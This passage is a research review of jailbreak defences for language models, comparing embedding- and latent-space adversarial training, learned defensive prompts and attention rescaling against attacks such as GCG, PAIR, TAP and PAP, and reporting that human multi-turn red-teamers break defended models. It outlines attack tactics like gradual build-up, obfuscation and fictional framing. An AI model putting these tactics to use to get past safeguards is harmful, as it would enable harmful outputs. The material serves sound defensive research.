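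CAT lowers GCG's success rate by 80% to 93% on every model. Its effect on PAIR ranges from an 89% reduction on Zephyr to none on Phi-3-Mini. CAPO does much better than CAT against PAIR on Phi-3-Mini and Mistral. On Mistral, some of that gain probably comes from over-refusal, because the CAPO model answers only about 64% of the simple questions in the Harmless set, compared with 100% for the CAT model. On Phi-3-Mini, the CAPO model answers more of these questions than the CAT model, 90% compared with 65%.

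Unlike HarmBench, this study included a control without attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained with CAPO's loss but no shifts, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-Mini. With a single-step attack in training, it fell by 62.5 points on Gemma. The shifts must therefore provide most of the protection against suffixes. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3 8B, by contrast, refusal training without attacks cut GCG's success rate sharply. Without shifts, CAPO's modest target may be so easy to reach that training barely changes the model. The control covered only GCG, so it doesn't show whether the shifts also cause the protection against PAIR.

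### Re-tests with more readable attacks

The original study left out PAP, TAP and the standard human-written templates. In 2025, Dékány and colleagues tested these attacks on the released CAT version of Zephyr and on CAT versions of newer models that they trained themselves.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B (released CAT) | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 85.0 → 2.5% | 25.0 → 0.0% | 15.0 → 2.5% |
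| GCG | 85.0 → 5.0% | 47.5 → 7.5% | 70.0 → 5.0% |
| Human-written templates | 100.0 → 5.0% | 82.5 → 5.0% | 100.0 → 2.5% |
| AutoDAN | 90.0 → 2.5% | 22.5 → 0.0% | 37.5 → 0.0% |
| PAP | 87.5 → 40.0% | 45.0 → 30.0% | 57.5 → 30.0% |
| TAP | 85.0 → 42.5% | 47.5 → 47.5% | 75.0 → 62.5% |
| PAIR | 97.5 → 42.5% | 67.5 → 70.0% | 82.5 → 72.5% |
| At least one attack | 100.0 → 70.0% | 90.0 → 82.5% | 100.0 → 92.5% |
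| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 98.8 → 50.8% | 98.0 → 48.4% | 99.2 → 52.4% |

CAT stops nearly all suffix and template attacks but leaves the models vulnerable to attacks that reword the request. On Llama 3 8B, it has no measurable effect against such attacks as TAP and PAIR.

HarmBench found the same split in R2D2. CAT's training contains no suffixes, so the split can't be unique to training on suffixes. Both methods attack harmful requests in their original wording, so neither shows the model rephrased versions of them.

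Better refusal of direct requests could explain most of R2D2's protection against templates, but it is a weaker explanation for CAT's. Before CAT, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B already refused at least 75% of direct requests, yet the templates still elicited most of the harmful behaviours. After CAT, the templates hardly worked. Training on text-free perturbations can evidently teach a model to refuse a familiar request even when it is wrapped in a persona.

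On 240 behaviours, PAIR succeeded against Zephyr 20.8% of the time, and PAP and TAP each succeeded 38.3% of the time. The PAIR figure is probably too high, since it is the highest of the three widely varying runs described earlier. The original study's 10.0% for PAIR lies within the range of those runs, so the two studies don't really conflict. The original evaluation didn't include PAP or TAP, the two attacks that break this model most reliably.

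Xhonneux and colleagues also ran PAIR on R2D2, and they report its success rate as 60.0% in their table but 40% in their text. Both figures are far above the 7.5% that Dékány and colleagues measured, which is another reason to trust HarmBench's higher estimate.

Rewordings that defeat one CAT model tend to defeat others. Dékány and colleagues took TAP prompts written against a CAT version of Zephyr and tried them on Llama 3 8B. The prompts succeeded 22.5% of the time on the undefended model and 47.5% of the time on its CAT version. PAIR prompts succeeded 22.5% and 45.0% of the time, respectively. CAT seems to have made Llama 3 more vulnerable to these prompts. One possible cause is the ordinary conversation in CAT's training data. It trains the model to give helpful answers, which may weaken its original refusals when a request doesn't resemble the harmful ones in training.

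The numerical precision of the model's weights also matters. Dékány and colleagues store weights in 4 bits by default to save memory. A CAT version of Zephyr that they trained and tested without this compression was weaker against both families of attack, with GCG succeeding 25.0% of the time and PAIR 75.0%.

### What CAT models refuse

The released CAT model refuses about half of XSTest's harmless requests but answers 97.5% of the Harmless set. R2D2 refuses most of both. XSTest's requests contain alarming words, while the Harmless set's only resemble HarmBench's in being phrased as commands. CAT's refusals therefore seem to depend more on dangerous vocabulary than on grammar, which would explain why harmful requests reworded in milder terms get through.

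Xhonneux and colleagues noticed R2D2's sensitivity to grammar when they chatted with it. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied when they asked politely, and asking politely also got it to give bomb-making instructions. When they rephrased HarmBench's requests politely, the requests succeeded 12.5% of the time on R2D2 and never on the CAT version of Zephyr, compared with 52.5% on undefended Zephyr. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers found several harmful replies that the classifier had missed. Still, politeness alone doesn't appear to defeat CAT. PAP and TAP also change the apparent purpose of the request.

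### Perturbing deeper layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the same idea to hidden activations, the numbers that a model's layers pass along as they process a prompt. Casper, Schulze and colleagues developed it in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) for failures that developers can't anticipate, and tested it on hidden triggers and novel attacks. Their perturbations only made the good reply less likely. In Sheshadri and colleagues' later version, the perturbations push the model toward a particular harmful reply, as they do in CAT.

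*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective for its own implementation of LAT:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < 6} \; \mathcal{L}\left(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta), y\right) - \mathcal{L}\left(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta), \tilde{y}\right)$$

In this formula, $f_\theta(x)$ is the activations at a chosen layer and $g_\theta$ is the rest of the model. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when a reply is improbable, so the attacker tries to make the safe reply $y$ improbable and the harmful reply $\tilde{y}$ probable. The inner step updates perturbations at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24 with 16 gradient steps, and the outer step updates a LoRA adapter four times. The bound of 6 is an absolute length, so it can't be compared directly with CAT's 0.075.

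Dékány and colleagues tested one released LAT model and trained others with the public code. The table shows versions trained with a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs on harmless prompts.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B, retrained | Llama 3 8B, released | Llama 3 8B, retrained | Qwen2.5 14B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 45.0% | 0.0% | 17.5% | 27.5% |
| Human-written templates | 80.0% | 25.0% | 52.5% | 2.5% |
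| PAP | 62.5% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| TAP | 85.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| PAIR | 85.0% | 20.0% | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| At least one attack | 97.5% | 40.0% | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 93.2% | 63.6% | 84.4% | 78.8% |

The released Llama 3 model is much more robust than the retrained one, and Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce its performance with the public code. The released model also refuses more harmless requests, which could account for part of the gap in robustness. But the retrained model is worse at easy science questions (57.9% against 73.1%), so the two differ in more than how readily they refuse. Conclusions about LAT on Llama 3 therefore depend heavily on which model one tests.

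LAT barely worked on Zephyr. The version in the table remained vulnerable to TAP and PAIR. Another version, which used ordinary fine-tuning instead of the drift penalty, cut PAIR's success rate to 27.5%, but its refusals came from a badly damaged model that scored 22.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

Even so, LAT did better than CAT against rewording on the other two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Across both models, PAIR succeeded on 32 of 80 behaviours after LAT and 57 after CAT, while TAP succeeded on 20 after LAT and 44 after CAT. CAT did better against GCG, which succeeded on 5 behaviours after CAT and 18 after LAT. Deeper layers may represent a request's meaning more than its wording, in which case perturbing them would imitate a rewrite better than perturbing the embeddings does. However, the Zephyr results don't support this idea, and the two methods also differ in other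 ways.

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) describes another variant, which perturbs only the activation dimensions most closely tied to safety. This simulates a jailbreak that suppresses the model's signals for refusal, and is meant to defend against disguised requests without needing written examples of them.

### Does the size of the perturbation or its starting point limit transfer?

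CAT's shifts may be too small to imitate a rewrite, and there is some theoretical reason to try larger ones. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves an upper bound on the error of simplified (linear) transformers under attack, and the bound falls as the perturbation radius in training grows. But these models are far simpler than a chatbot, so the result may not hold for a chatbot that faces a persuasive story.

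Experiments on perturbation size are inconclusive. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the size, $\epsilon$, on Gemma and reported in their main text that larger perturbations made the model more robust and less useful, but their appendix describes the opposite trend. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to continuous attacks and its resistance to GCG, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models. None of these results cover rewording attacks such as PAIR. On Phi-3-Mini, according to the published settings, CAT used perturbations of up to 0.3 and PAIR still succeeded 40.0% of the time, while CAPO used 0.05 and reduced PAIR's success rate to zero. The two methods also differed in their losses and training lengths, but larger perturbations alone aren't enough to stop PAIR.

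There is better evidence on the starting point. Dékány and colleagues trained versions of Zephyr with different mixtures of plain requests and persuasive rewrites, with and without perturbations:

| Harmful examples in training | PAP | TAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written templates | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed plain requests only (CAT) | 47.5% | 30.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 45.6% |
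| 90% perturbed plain requests, 10% unperturbed rewrites | 17.5% | 17.5% | 35.0% | 15.0% | 7.5% | 51.2% |
| 90% perturbed plain requests, 10% perturbed rewrites | 12.5% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 57.6% |
| Perturbed rewrites only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 93.6% |
| Unperturbed rewrites only (PAP-AT) | 2.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 94.0% |

When only a tenth of the perturbations started from PAP's rewrites, PAP, TAP and PAIR all became much less successful. CAT's weakness to rewording therefore seems to come mostly from where its perturbations start. The drops for TAP and PAIR are transfer, since neither attack was used in training, but the drop for PAP is not.

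Perturbing the rewrites also protects against suffixes, reducing GCG's success rate from 55.0% to 2.5%. Over-refusal can't explain this drop, because both models answered about 94% of XSTest's harmless requests. The templates' success rate also fell, from 57.5% to 10.0%, although neither model trained on plain harmful requests. The lack of plain requests can therefore explain at most part of PAP-AT's weakness to templates. Each row is a single training run, and XSTest scores vary a good deal between runs, but the differences for GCG and the templates are large.

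Training on small embedding shifts protects well against suffixes, even though the allowed set of shifts includes neither suffixes nor rewrites. This may be because a suffix leaves the harmful request in the prompt and only has to weaken the model's reaction to it, whereas a rewrite replaces the words the model reacts to. A model that has learned to refuse while an attacker tampers with its embeddings might resist such weakening in general.

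*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces WARDEN, which gives more weight to the examples on which the model does worst under attack. WARDEN leaves the continuous attack unchanged, so if the attack starts from plain requests, training still includes no reworded versions of them.

*SecPO* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained with ten adjustable embeddings per example, which started as common words such as "the" and "and". Across six configurations, attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of written attacks. Continuous perturbations took less compute during training than a GCG search, but here they protected no better than written attacks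 did.

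## Small defences trained on one kind of attack

The defences described so far change a model's weights or add an adapter, which can have millions of new weights. A developer can instead leave the weights unchanged and add something much smaller, such as about ten thousand numbers that adjust the model's internal signals, or a short string of tokens in the prompt. Researchers report that both protect against a broad range of attacks, and their results include the strongest evidence yet that training on one kind of attack protects against others.

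### Rescaling attention heads

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, describe a defence that acts on attention heads, the components through which each token draws on information from earlier tokens. Suffixes appear to work partly through attention, so this is a natural place to intervene. AttentionSwitch multiplies the output $o$ of a chosen head by a factor $\alpha$:

$$\hat{o} = \alpha\, o, \qquad \alpha = \exp\left[\log 5 \cdot \tanh\left(\frac{\tilde{q}^{\top} w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right]$$

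Here $\tilde{q}$ is the head's query at that token, a list of $d$ numbers that helps determine which tokens the head attends to. The factor always lies between 1/5 and 5, so the defence can weaken or strengthen a head's output but can't change its direction. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ for each head and the choice of which heads to rescale, 20% of them by default. The scaling applies only while the model processes the prompt.

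The smaller of the two training sets has 30 examples. Obidov and colleagues pair 15 harmful prompts with refusals like those each model already gives, and 15 harmless prompts with the undefended model's replies. Training takes about a minute on average.

### Training on one family at a time

In one experiment, the 15 harmful prompts came from a single source. The models rejected an average of 96.44% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests, 98.32% after training on human-crafted jailbreaks, 97.18% after training on GCG suffixes, and 96.58% after training on a mixture of all three. By these averages, the kind of attack used in training made little difference.

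The averages cover five models: DeepSeek 7B, OpenChat 3.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Vicuna 13B and Gemma 3 27B. Before training, these models already rejected an average of 71.2% of the same prompts, from 43.22% for OpenChat to 87.47% for Llama.

The averages also cover nine kinds of test prompt, with 235 prompts of each kind. Six kinds come from automated token searches, including PEZ, GBDA and UAT, which are weak attacks. The other three are plain requests, human jailbreaks and PAIR, and only the last two are readable attacks.

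The next table shows the share of prompts that the models did not reject, averaged over the five models. This share is slightly higher than an attack success rate, since a reply can fail to refuse and still be useless.

| Harmful prompts in training | Plain requests | Human jailbreaks | PAIR | GCG | All nine kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 9.6% | 42.8% | 51.1% | 30.5% | 28.8% |
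| Plain requests | 0.7% | 5.6% | 6.2% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| Human jailbreaks | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| GCG | 0.9% | 6.3% | 7.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Protection transferred in both directions. Training on GCG cut the success of human jailbreaks and PAIR by 85% each, and training on human jailbreaks cut GCG's success by 92%. R2D2 reduced PAIR's success by only 18% in HarmBench.

Over-refusal can't explain these results. The undefended models refused 8.6% of XSTest's harmless requests, and the single-family versions refused between 10.3% and 11.4%. The same training data can make models much less helpful when used with another method. When Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on 30 mixed examples, the models rejected 96.14% of attacks but gave helpful replies to only 24.64% of ordinary instructions.

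However, training on plain requests worked about as well as training on GCG suffixes, and slightly better against both readable attacks. The suffixes therefore seem to add nothing to the protection against readable jailbreaks. The defence probably mostly strengthens existing refusals, since the models rejected 90.4% of plain requests before any training. Human jailbreaks may add a little more, since training on them protected four of the five models against GCG better than training on plain requests did.

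The results may also depend on which harmful prompts were chosen, since there were only 15. On DeepSeek, 27.2% of human jailbreaks succeeded after training on the mixture, which included five human jailbreaks, compared with 10.2% after training on GCG, which included none. Differences of a point or two between the averages therefore mean little.

### Fixed and re-optimized test prompts

Obidov and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models only in a separate test, so the prompts behind these averages were evidently fixed beforehand. A fixed suffix can make a defence look better than it is. Suppose $\mathcal{L}_0(s)$ and $\mathcal{L}_1(s)$ measure how unlikely the affirmative opening is after suffix $s$, on the undefended and defended models respectively. If $s_0$ is the best suffix against the undefended model, then

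$$\min_s \mathcal{L}_1(s) \le \mathcal{L}_1(s_0).$$

The best suffix against the defended model works at least as well as the old one and may work much better. GCG fits each suffix closely to one set of weights, so a small change to the model can stop that suffix from working while leaving many others that would work.

Dékány and colleagues measured this effect on their own defences. Suffixes made for undefended Zephyr succeeded 20.0% of the time on PAP-AT, the persuasion-trained version, while suffixes made for PAP-AT itself succeeded 47.5% of the time. The rates for MixAT were 0.0% and 12.5%, so someone who tested it only with the Zephyr suffixes would have concluded that GCG never works on it.

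In the separate test of AttentionSwitch, GCG optimized its suffixes against the defended model, and PAIR revised its prompts using that model's replies. The defence had trained on 15 plain requests, as in the single-family experiment, so the results are directly comparable:

| Prompts not rejected | Undefended | Defended, fixed prompts | Defended, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, five-model average | 30.5% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
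| PAIR, five-model average | 51.1% | 6.2% | 18.5% |
| GCG on DeepSeek 7B | 41.7% | 7.2% | 28.5% |
| PAIR on Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5% | 1.7% | 21.7% |

The average reduction falls from over 85% to about 64% for both the suffix attack and the readable one, neither of which was in the training data. That is still substantial, but in some cases most of the protection disappears. On Llama, PAIR's success rate falls by 94% with fixed prompts but by only 24% with new ones.

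Even the new suffixes may understate the danger. Only 9.4% of GCG prompts got past undefended Llama 3.1 8B in this study, whereas Dékány and colleagues measured a 57.5% success rate on the same model. The studies used different requests and judges, but a gap this wide suggests that the GCG prompts here were weak. If so, the undefended models are also more vulnerable than the table shows, and the true reduction could be larger or smaller than 64%.

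Obidov and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR only against the plain-request version, so the best evidence that training on human jailbreaks protects against suffixes, and vice versa, still comes from fixed prompts. Running both attacks on the other two single-family versions would be an easy way to check that evidence, because those versions train quickly.

### Learning a defensive prompt

A defensive prompt is a string of tokens that the developer adds to every user's message. A search much like GCG can find one, with the goal reversed so that the string makes a refusal more likely.

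Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, propose a method of this kind called RPO. It looks for the defensive string $p$ that works best against the worst available attack:

$$\min_p \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\tilde{x}^{\star}, p), \qquad \tilde{x}^{\star} = \arg\min_{\tilde{x} \in A(x)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\tilde{x}, p)$$

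$A(x)$ is the set of jailbroken versions of the request $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the harmful reply is probable, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is low when a refusal is. The search takes 500 steps on Llama 2 7B Chat with 25 harmful requests:

1. Every 50 steps, run GCG and PAIR afresh with the current defensive string in place. Use the hand-written jailbreaks unchanged.
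2. For each request, keep whichever attack makes the harmful reply most probable.
3. At every step, try replacing tokens in the defensive string and keep the replacement that makes a refusal most probable.

The result is a 20-token string that the developer places after the user's message.

RPO trains on both suffixes and readable jailbreaks, so its results against GCG, PAIR and templates say little about transfer. Zhou and colleagues also tested it on four attacks that were absent from training, and concluded that it is "universally effective as a defense for harmful queries". Their figures show success rates without and with the string:

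| Attack | In training? | Vicuna 13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 65.6 → 17.8% | 22.3 → 9.0% |
| PAIR | Yes | 50.3 → 32.5% | 33.8 → 31.2% |
| Few-shot examples | No | 32.2 → 13.0% | 9.3 → 7.0% |
| TAP | No | 53.6 → 37.2% | 37.6 → 35.8% |
| PAP | No | 20.1 → 17.7% | 11.6 → 10.9% |
| AutoDAN | No | 65.9 → 59.5% | 0.5 → 0.2% |

Every rate fell, but "universally effective" is too strong. On GPT-4, the string cut GCG's success by 60% and TAP's by only 5%.

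RPO also did little against hand-written jailbreaks on Vicuna, even though its training included them. Their success rate on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviours, fell only from 79% to 70%. This may be because RPO's selection step picks the attack that makes the harmful reply most probable, which is almost exactly what GCG optimizes for. The hand-written jailbreaks never succeeded on Llama 2 even without the defence, so RPO may seldom have selected them and may have trained mostly on suffixes.

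Zhou and colleagues also offer a theorem about unseen attackers, but it doesn't support their case. They say the defence may weaken as the unseen attacker becomes stronger than the one used in training. In the printed inequality, however, the corresponding term has a plus sign, so the guaranteed improvement grows as the unseen attacker gets stronger.

PAT, a method that Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, introduced, is a cleaner test because it trains only against suffixes. It alternates between updating a 20-token attack suffix and a 15-token defensive prefix, for 100 rounds. The prefix minimizes

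$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}},$$

where the first term rewards good answers to ordinary questions and the second rewards refusals of the attacked requests.

Mo and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker doesn't know the prefix, since a developer can keep it secret. They also ran a harder test, in which the attacker knows the defence and adapts to it. These are the success rates on Vicuna 7B:

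| Attack | Undefended | Prefix hidden | Attack adapted to the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% |

Adapted attacks succeed far more often than the hidden-prefix results suggest. PAT still reduced the success rate of adapted GCG by 75% and of adapted PAIR by 73%, so its protection carried over almost completely to PAIR, a readable attack it never trained on. Results on Llama 2 7B were similar.

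Mo and colleagues tested classic human-written jailbreaks only on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where they rarely worked even without the defence. For example, the success rate of AIM, a persona prompt, fell from 10% to 1% on GPT-3.5 and from 8% to 1% on GPT-4.

### The same prompts on Llama 3

In 2025, Dékány and colleagues tested the released RPO and PAT strings on Llama 3 8B, along with a PAT prefix they trained themselves using the public code. They used the same 40 HarmBench behaviours as in their MixAT tests.

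| Attack | Undefended | RPO | PAT, released | PAT, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 25.0% | 17.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 47.5% | 60.0% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| Human-written templates | 82.5% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| PAP | 45.0% | 35.0% | 42.5% | 37.5% |
| TAP | 47.5% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| PAIR | 67.5% | 35.0% | 30.0% | 22.5% |
| AutoDAN | 22.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| At least one attack | 90.0% | 100.0% | 72.5% | 82.5% |
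| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 98.0% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 79.2% |

RPO gave no protection against GCG or the templates, although its training included both. The rise in GCG's success is only five behaviours and could be chance, but it is hard to reconcile with the original tests. In those tests, GCG never succeeded against RPO on Llama 2 and succeeded 1% of the time on Vicuna, even when it optimized a new suffix for 500 steps with the defence in place.

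One likely reason is the change of model. Zhou and colleagues optimized their string on Llama 2, and a string that GCG-style search finds on one model may work quite differently on another. Dékány and colleagues didn't train a new RPO string on Llama 3, so we can't tell from their test whether the method is weak or the string doesn't suit the model. The string also lowered the MT-Bench score from 68.6 to 45.1 out of 100, which suggests that it disrupts Llama 3's replies in general. Some of the drop in PAIR's and TAP's success may therefore come from worse answers.

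The change of model is a poorer explanation for PAT, since retraining the prefix didn't help. Here the two studies agree better than they first appear to. GCG's success rate of 27.5% against the released prefix is close to the 23% that Mo and colleagues measured with adapted attacks, though far above the 1% in their main results. Those main results also came from an easier test, because the team took the training and test requests from the same dataset, AdvBench.

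The template figures are high partly because a behaviour in the re-test apparently counts as broken if any one template works, while Mo and colleagues reported each human-written jailbreak separately. This doesn't explain RPO's result, though, because the undefended model was scored the same way and did better.

PAT still protects Llama 3 against some readable attacks. The released prefix cuts PAIR's success by 56% and TAP's by 58%, compared with 42% for GCG, the only attack it was trained on. But it also cuts compliance with direct requests by 80%, and lowers the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answers by 26 percentage points. Much of the protection against PAIR and TAP probably comes from the model refusing more readily, which does almost nothing against PAP's politer rewrites.

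## Expert human attackers against models that resist automated attacks

GCG and PAIR can adapt to a defence, but each follows one fixed method and has to break the model with a single message. A person can talk to the model for several turns, notice what it refuses and try something else. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, commissioned experienced red-teamers to attack four defended models this way, and compared their results with those of six automated attacks.

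### The defended models

All four models are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct:

- **RR** (representation rerouting) is the circuit-breaker model of Zou, Phan and colleagues. They fine-tuned it on harmful requests with harmful replies, so that it can no longer process such text normally and often produces gibberish instead.
- **LAT** is Sheshadri and colleagues' model, trained on perturbed hidden activations.
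- **DERTA** learned to refuse partway through a harmful reply as well as at the start.
- **CYGNET** is a closed model from the company Gray Swan AI that also uses circuit breakers.

Li and colleagues tested whether general training that stops automated attacks also stops human experts. They left out defences trained against a particular attack, such as R2D2, so their study can't show how well suffix training or persuasion training works against human attackers.

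### The attackers and the review of their successes

Most of the red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before release. All were native English speakers with university degrees, and a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. At least six worked on each defence. They used an ordinary chat interface, had no access to the model's weights or output probabilities, and could not write the start of the model's reply.

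Each behaviour went through the following steps:

1. One red-teamer had up to 30 minutes to break the model.
2. If the result was only a partial success, a second red-teamer started afresh, without seeing the first attempt.
3. A reviewer checked any attempt that its author rated fully successful. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer tried, and a second reviewer checked that result.
4. GPT-4o, with HarmBench's grading instructions, made the final check and could only reject successes.

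GPT-4o graded the automated attacks first, and a person then reviewed everything it had marked as harmful. The human attacks were graded more strictly, since GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the successes that reviewers had approved. Lenient grading is therefore unlikely to explain the human attackers' advantage.

### Results

The table gives success rates on 240 HarmBench behaviours, none about copyright. GPTFuzzer generates readable jailbreak prompts automatically.

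| Attack | Readable? | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | Mostly | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| GCG | No | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoPrompt | No | 1.2% | 0.0% | 23.8% | – |
| PAIR | Yes | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 0.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 0.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | Yes | 0.8% | 0.0% | 34.2% | – |
| Zero-Shot | Yes | 1.7% | 3.8% | 16.2% | – |
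| At least one automated attack | | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0.0% |

The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' tests, possibly with a different system prompt, so they aren't directly comparable with the human figure. The human figure counts only successes before CYGNET's circuit breaker first triggered. The API let red-teamers continue after that point, which raised their success rate to 77.5%.

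Human attackers had a higher success rate than the six automated attacks combined, by 43 percentage points on RR, 65 on LAT and 20 on DERTA. The human rate on RR was 51.7%, and every automated attack on DERTA succeeded at least 16% of the time, so the abstract's description of human success above 70% against defences with single-digit automated rates is oversimplified.

Readability doesn't explain the gap between human and automated attacks. RR and LAT resist GCG, which optimizes suffixes, but they also resist PAIR, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, which produce readable prompts. On DERTA, the best suffix attack and the best readable one were almost equally successful.

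Successful attacks took an average of 12.6 minutes on DERTA and 17.3 minutes on LAT, with the other two models in between. Half an hour was evidently enough for most behaviours, and a real attacker who wants only one behaviour could spend far longer on it.

Li and colleagues didn't test their red-teamers against undefended Llama 3 8B, so the relative reduction in attack success can't be calculated. The defences may have made the red-teamers' work harder without stopping them. One red-teamer found the LAT model only slightly more difficult than ordinary Llama 3, while others called it one of the hardest models they had faced.

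Several attackers also complained that the defended models rejected harmless questions, and one considered all of the models too safe to be useful. These are only impressions, but they suggest that over-refusal contributed to the automated attacks' low success rates.

In a separate test, the red-teamers tried to recover biosecurity knowledge that a training method called RMU was meant to remove from the model. They had 240 hours in total, with no limit per question. On 43 questions, their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined.

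### The released conversations

Li and colleagues published the successful attacks as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), a dataset of 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. It includes the time taken, the main tactic and the attacker's comments. Li and colleagues left out the models' replies and many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

Each conversation has one of seven labels:

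| Tactic | General idea |
|---|---|
| Direct request | Ask plainly |
| Echoing | Have the model repeat or expand on a harmful statement |
| Hidden intention streamline | Build up to the harmful request through turns that look harmless |
| Injection | Supply input designed to produce a particular output |
| Obfuscation | Hide the harmful content among harmless material |
| Output format | Ask for a particular style or layout |
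| Request framing | Put the request in a context that favours compliance, such as fiction |

Direct requests, obfuscation and the gradual approach worked on all four defences. The success of other tactics depended more on the defence. Some red-teamers relied heavily on one tactic against CYGNET, found that it barely worked on LAT, and looked for another. PAIR can also vary its approach, but only within its few standard strategies.

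MHJ contains only successful jailbreaks, so researchers cannot calculate each tactic's success rate from it. Some prompts in its obfuscation category use unusual characters, which makes the distinction between suffixes and semantic jailbreaks less clear. But a person chose those characters for a purpose, whereas GCG picks tokens only for their effect on the model's output.

### Is the advantage human, or does it come from having several turns?

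The red-teamers took more than one turn in 91.6% of their successful HarmBench attacks, while the automated attacks had to succeed in one. The red-teamers could also send as many messages as the time limit allowed, restart a conversation and choose among three temperature settings, which control how random the replies are. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of these advantages from the effect of having humans write the attacks.

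Li and colleagues' comparison lacks an automated multi-turn attack as a control. Crescendo, one such attack, starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden material, building on the model's own replies. Li and colleagues left it out because its code wasn't yet public. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) later ran Crescendo on the same RR model, with a language model writing the prompts.

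They tried ten harmful objectives, with up to ten turns per attempt. Automated Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of attempts on ordinary Llama 3 8B and 54.2% on RR, a relative reduction of 16%. Zou and colleagues had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks on RR. An automated attack that uses several turns can therefore break a defence that stops most single-turn attacks, without a human writing the prompts.

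The similarity between Crescendo's 54.2% and the red-teamers' 51.7% means little, because the first is the share of attempts that succeeded across ten objectives and the second is the share of 240 behaviours elicited after up to three people had tried. Crescendo's results also varied widely by objective, from 7.1% to 94.4% on RR. A rate of 7.1% is impossible with the intended 20 attempts per objective, so some attempts must be missing from the calculation. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the language model's judgments of success sometimes conflicted with their own definition.

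### Human prompts replayed in one turn

The opposite control keeps the human prompts but removes the turns. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, replayed MHJ's conversations on four models, then merged each conversation's prompts into one message using three fixed formats:

| Model | Several turns | One turn, lowest to highest of three formats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% |
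| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% |

Merging the turns raised the success rate in six of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in the other six. Ha and colleagues emphasize gains of up to 17.5 points, which they calculate by taking the best of the three formats for each conversation. This gives the single-turn attack three chances instead of one.

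Their threshold for success was also low, at 0.25 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. If only replies with the maximum score count as successes, the several-turn version succeeds 31.7% of the time on GPT-4o mini, and the merged versions between 15.6% and 22.9%. Attacks over several turns may therefore draw out more complete harmful answers, at least from that model.

Still, most of these human attacks work without a multi-turn conversation, even though red-teamers developed them against other models and nobody adjusted them for the new ones. Multiple turns may matter more for finding an attack than for using it. However, MHJ contains only attacks that had already succeeded, and Ha and colleagues didn't test the four defences that the red-teamers had faced.

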